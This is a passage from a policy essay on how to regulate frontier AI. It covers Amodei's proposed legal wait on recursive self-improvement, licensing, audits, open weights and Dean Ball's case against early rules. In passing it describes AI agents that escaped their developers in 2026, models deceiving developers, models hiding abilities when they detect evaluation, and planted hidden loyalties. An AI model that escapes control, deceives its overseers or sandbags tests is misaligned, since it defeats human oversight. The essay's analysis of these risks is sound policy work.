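On 30 November Amodei turned the plan into principles for legislation. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" and instead proposes a legal speed limit on recursive self-improvement. A developer would have to wait before using a new frontier model to build more capable ones. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that he recommends a wait of 60 to 90 days, but that Anthropic has adopted only 14. The company also delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January.

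A 14-day wait would have little effect at first. If each generation of models takes six months to build, the wait would make the cycle about 8% longer, while 60 to 90 days would make it a third to a half longer. The effect would grow as AI research sped up, so the rule would slow a runaway process much more than it slows today's research. If a generation took one month, 14 days would make the cycle nearly 50% longer, and 60 to 90 days would make it three to four times as long. However fast research became, a developer that waited 60 days each time could go through no more than about six generations a year. A developer could weaken the rule by making many small improvements, none of which counted as a new frontier model.

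Competition explains much of the gap between 14 days and 60. METR found in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help, so a company that waits alone gives up a real advantage. Anthropic had argued in June that a credible slowdown would require several leading laboratories in several countries to stop, each able to verify that the others had done so (Quartz, 2026).

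An agreement between companies might also be illegal. Competitors who agree to produce less usually break antitrust law, and Lawfare warns that a court could treat a joint pause the same way. It discusses a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which a developer pauses when its model fails a test for dangerous capabilities. Other developers then pause work on similar models until someone has dealt with the danger. Firmer commitments would make such an agreement more likely to hold but harder to defend in court. Amodei accepts that some forms of coordination would need the government's help.

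The heads of OpenAI, SpaceX, Google DeepMind and Microsoft quickly backed the September essay, but Jensen Huang, who runs the chip maker Nvidia, opposed slowing down. OpenAI's leaders published their own proposal on the day of Amodei's second essay. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman want evolving limits on how far AI surpasses human intelligence. They named no government body to enforce these limits.

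Some critics don't want the companies to set the pace at all. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that when Amodei proposed a slowdown, Anthropic was ahead of its competitors and about to sell shares to the public. A leader can gain from a slowdown that preserves the current ranking. But Amodei's version would bind only the best models. A post defending Anthropic's position, archived by The Code, argues that this hurts the leading laboratories and helps their challengers, including developers of open weights. Pope made the same prediction in 2023 about a pause that applied equally to all the leaders. Because only the best models would be bound, pacing would also do nothing about a less careful developer until that developer had nearly caught up.

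### Licensing and the power to block a model

The US government has already blocked models without needing a licensing law. In June 2026, export controls barred foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which kept Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days. *'All Together Now' in AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that the government then restricted OpenAI's models as well. A rule based on customers' nationality can reduce misuse by foreign rivals, but it does little to prevent loss of control, because a model that escapes its developer is dangerous whoever the customers are.

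The June order gave the executive the power of a licensing body without the usual limits, which let applicants read the criteria, see the reasons for a refusal and appeal. Amodei now proposes a formal version, in which government agencies, or testers they license, would check frontier models for risks involving biology, hacking, loss of control and national security. They could stop a model's release or even its training. Parekh's *Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027* (2026) calls this "close to a license to train", and notes that Amodei wants a defined process to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions.

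Six weeks earlier, Politico had published a much weaker bill that Anthropic was circulating in Congress. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. Independent evaluators, who could be paid by the developers they evaluated, would have 72 hours to report such a risk to the Commerce Department. The government would then have to convince a court.

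A test for "imminent" danger suits people who expect a model's faults to appear early. But a model with a well-hidden goal might give no sign of danger until it acted, so anyone who fears deceptive alignment would find the test nearly useless. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that the bill might make a dangerous model harder to stop than it is today, and calls the bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bill by Representatives Obernolte and Trahan.

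The bill would also have overridden some state laws on disclosure and incident reporting. Safety advocates reacted angrily to the bill as a whole, and Anthropic promised to revise it, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. Amodei says in his November essay that a federal law should mostly set a minimum that states can exceed.

A licence for publishing a model's weights would probably be harder to get than a licence for selling access to the same model, because anyone could then remove the safeguards. Critics see such licensing as a way for large companies to shut out free competitors. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* compares it to letting the makers of patented drugs design the approval process for cheap generic ones. The comparison is weaker if the rules apply only to frontier models, which few small companies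 build. But a newcomer that did build one would face the full cost of compliance with much less revenue.

### Transparency and audits

California's Senate Bill 53, signed in 2025, lets developers decide what to build but requires them to tell the public and the state more about it. The largest developers must publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks, and all frontier developers must report critical safety incidents. Such rules suit people who don't know how hard AI is to control, because the disclosures provide evidence. The rules still allow developers to release model weights openly, and they shift power only slightly, from companies to the officials, auditors and journalists who can use the information.

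The European Union has stronger powers. Its AI Act requires developers of models with "systemic risk" to test them, reduce serious risks, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents, though it doesn't require approval before release. Models trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations are presumed to carry this risk. The Next Web reported in August 2026 that the European Commission could now evaluate such models, restrict their sale and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

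The Act exempts developers of open models, whose weights are published under a free licence, from some of the paperwork, unless the model is capable enough to pose systemic risk. A developer can still publish such a model, but must show that it has reduced the risks, which is difficult when users can undo the safeguards.

The first major test of these powers may concern the agents that escaped in 2026. Reuters reported in December that, according to Bloomberg, the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month. The Next Web reported in October that some lawyers argue the Act's research exemption covers the escapes. If they are right, the law is weakest inside AI companies' own labs, where they first run their most capable models.

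The United States has relied on voluntary commitments, set out in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which leading AI companies signed on 29 September 2026. Reuters reported on 3 December, in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so the companies are to choose their auditors before they know the standards. A company that breaks its commitments faces mainly embarrassment, though the accord can still produce useful evidence.

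### Rules on uses, and support for open models

Howard would instead regulate what people do with AI and leave its development alone. The AI Act has some rules of this kind, such as its ban on social scoring, in which authorities or companies rate people's behaviour and treat them worse for it. Anyone may publish a model's weights under such rules, so power spreads to whoever has the skill and chips to use them. But the AI Act exempts systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, the uses that matter most for a takeover.

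Courts can also punish harmful uses by making companies pay for the damage. This gives developers a reason to be careful even about harms that no legislator foresaw. Amodei doesn't want companies to be protected from such claims just because they complied with safety rules. But compensation works poorly for the largest disasters. No company could pay for a pandemic that killed millions, and there might be no court to sue in if people permanently lost control of AI, so the threat of a lawsuit gives companies too little reason to prevent these disasters.

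Supporters of open AI often want governments to do more than leave it alone. In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, Konwinski (2026) calls for a research commons, a shared institution with enough computing power, talent and access to the best models to work at the frontier. He argues that broad participation is how people avoid catastrophic failure. This assumes that more researchers will find faults faster than more users will cause them. Even someone who rejects that assumption could find the commons useful, because it could publish research and let outsiders study models without releasing every model's weights. Whoever allocated the computing time would also gain some power, so a commons that depended on one government would be a weak defence against that government.

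### The case against acting early

Dean Ball, a lead writer of the Trump administration's 2025 AI Action Plan, thinks superintelligence is 80–90% likely within 20 years but opposes most plans to regulate it now. He told Wiblin in September 2025 that regulation "invites path dependency". Once a government has created an agency and companies have organised around its rules, both have reasons to keep the arrangement even if it turns out to be wrong.

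He sees several ways regulation could go wrong. Laws aimed at rogue AI could concentrate power further by harming open models, which he regards as a possible check on companies worth $50 trillion. Interest groups could capture a central regulator and use it to protect jobs from automation. Nobody yet knows what future AI will look like, the same uncertainty that divided Byrnes and Belrose, and a model that updates its own weights as it works may need very different rules from one whose weights stay fixed.

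The change in Amodei's own proposals supports part of this argument. In September he suggested either limiting the computing power companies use for capabilities research or blocking models that became too capable without matching safeguards. By the end of November he preferred to block such models. If Congress had quickly passed a limit on computing power, Amodei, its leading advocate, might have wanted a different law eleven weeks later. Ball also expects thresholds based on training computation, like the one in the AI Act, to become outdated. He would rather regulate companies that spend a great deal on research, much as governments supervise banks.

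The main reply is that some harms can't be repaired afterwards. A government can repeal a bad law, even if slowly, but it can't recall published model weights or reverse an extinction. Waiting can also let a bad arrangement become permanent. If a few companies become rich enough to write their own rules, or a government acquires an army of obedient machines, voters may have no later chance to choose something better.

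Ball's argument is therefore stronger against detailed technical rules and large new agencies than against measures that leave room to change course later. He accepts much of this. He opposed California's first major AI safety bill in 2024. In 2025, after new models impressed him, he supported Senate Bill 53 because he thinks transparency and whistleblower protections help in almost any future. Legislators could also reduce the risk of lock-in by making a law expire unless they vote to renew it.

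### Measures that both sides could accept

People who fear misaligned AI and those who fear obedient AI in the wrong hands both need to know what happens inside AI laboratories, so incident reporting is probably the easiest measure for them to agree on. The White House has also set up a hotline with China for AI incidents. Under Senate Bill 53, a loss of control counts as a critical incident only if it causes death or injury. The attack on Hugging Face injured nobody, so it would qualify only under a separate clause on models that deceive their developers in ways that greatly increase the danger. A better law would cover serious near misses, as air safety reporting does.

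Whistleblowers can reveal what a company leaves out of its reports. An engineer might notice that monitoring is switched off, or that an executive has asked for an unusual change to a model's training. California's law mainly protects employees whose work involves managing critical safety risks. An engineer who finds a hidden loyalty in a model may not do that kind of work, so people worried about coups have good reason to want broader protection.

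Outside evaluators could look for hidden loyalties directly. Amodei's embedded evaluators would examine both finished models and the training process, where a saboteur would have to act. He designed them mainly to check safety promises, but the same access would let them compare the instructions that executives approved with those that engineers used. The evaluators would need protection from both the company and the government, because a company could dismiss an auditor to avoid awkward questions, and a president who appoints the auditors could use them to plant a loyalty.

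Limits on government use of AI appeal to both camps in principle. They include a ban on mass censorship, a requirement that agencies get a warrant before buying personal data, and a rule that military AI must refuse illegal orders. But governments would have to restrict themselves, and the AI Act's exemption for national security suggests that even a cautious legislature may leave these limits out. A later leader could also repeal them. The limits work best with courts and inspectors that the leader can't easily replace.

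The defensive technologies that Vitalik Buterin wants to speed up could also appeal to both sides. His 2023 essay *My techno-optimism* lists cleaner indoor air, early detection of new diseases, more secure software and better ways to check claims online. An air filter removes a virus whether it came from a terrorist, a misaligned AI or nature, so people can agree to buy filters without agreeing on the source of the danger. Filters also give nobody power over anyone else. But defensive tools take years to install, and nobody knows whether they would work against an opponent much cleverer than the people who designed them.

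Buterin has also suggested a way to pause AI without putting one country in charge. In 2025 he described chips that would need weekly approval from three international bodies to keep running. The bodies would have to approve every chip or none, so they could not exempt their allies. He envisioned using this system in an emergency to cut the world's computing power for AI by 90% to 99% for a year or two. The plan would fail if a country built chips that didn't need approval, but it addresses Belrose's fear of tyranny better than most plans for a pause do.

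Narayanan and Kapoor recommend similar measures, although they start from the opposite premise: they expect AI to remain a normal technology. In "AI as Normal Technology" they argue for resilience, which means preparing society to absorb shocks and recover. They favour incident reporting, protection for whistleblowers, more technical expertise in government and help for defenders who want to adopt AI. They oppose restricting powerful AI to a few actors because they think this creates single points of failure. If everyone relies on the same few models, one fault or theft can affect everyone.

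Resilience is a good policy against disasters a society can recover from. It helps much less against a permanent loss of control, and Narayanan and Kapoor accept that limitation partly because they consider such an outcome unlikely. Pessimists can support all the measures they propose but will want more.

Sceptics and concerned experts could both support restrictions that take effect only when tests find a dangerous ability, without first agreeing on how likely that is. One possible trigger is a finding that AI can replicate itself and avoid deactivation. In the Forecasting Research Institute's debate, the median sceptic thought this finding 1% likely by 2030, and the median concerned participant thought it 25% likely. If it triggered restrictions costing $100 billion, the expected cost would be $1 billion by the sceptic's forecast and $25 billion by the concerned participant's, but the concerned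 participant would also expect far more benefit.

A rule that applies once a model reaches a set level of capability depends on accurate tests. Models increasingly recognise when they are being evaluated, so a capable model might hide an ability and pass. Evaluators would have to examine records of real use and the model's internal activity as well as its test scores. The two sides would also have to agree on the threshold before any model reached it, because afterwards each could argue for the threshold that gave the result it wanted.

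### Where agreement ends

Both sides can support giving hospitals, utilities and software maintainers early access to the best AI for defence. People who fear concentrated power want the weights published eventually, but people who fear misuse or loss of control may never want the most dangerous models' weights published.

An open letter in July 2026 argued that open weights make it easier to develop safeguards. According to Forkast, Amodei rejected this and cited AISI's findings that the safeguards of current open models work poorly. Both claims can be true, because outsiders with the weights can study a model more thoroughly and develop better safeguards, but nobody can make the people who download it use them.

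Willison quotes Anthropic as saying it "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models". Anthropic instead wants to restrict China's access to American chips and to stop companies from using its models' outputs on an industrial scale to train their own. Forkast sees this partly as a request for the state to protect Anthropic's intellectual property. These measures would do that, and they would also slow some of the main publishers of strong open-weights models. Anthropic's commercial interest is a reason to check its evidence carefully, but it doesn't make a model that can't be recalled any less dangerous.

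Amodei's principles could still amount to a ban on the most capable open models. They would block a model that became more capable without matching gains in safety and security. A company that keeps its weights private can meet that condition by guarding them and monitoring its customers, but a developer that publishes its weights can do neither. A sufficiently capable open model might therefore never qualify, however carefully it was trained.

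The effect of regulating models by capability depends on whether officials measure capability against the frontier or against a fixed level of danger. If the rules cover only models near the frontier, developers can release the weights of a model as capable as one that officials blocked a year earlier, provided the frontier has since advanced. This keeps open models legal but only delays the danger. If the rules cover every model that can, for example, help an amateur make a biological weapon, those models stay restricted. But as training gets cheaper, more developers will be able to build them, and officials will have to watch all of those developers.

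Ball told Wiblin that making sure nobody could build a dangerous open model would require "massive government intrusion into private life", which he would not accept. He thinks governments should instead make responsible development easy for most people, and rely on intelligence work, checks on orders of synthetic DNA and rapid vaccine production to deal with the rest. He admitted that he might be wrong and that open models might turn out to be terrible. Finding out by publishing the weights is acceptable to someone who expects a single failure to be survivable, but not to someone who expects it to be permanent. Evaluators and incident reports can narrow this disagreement only if they produce convincing evidence before the release.
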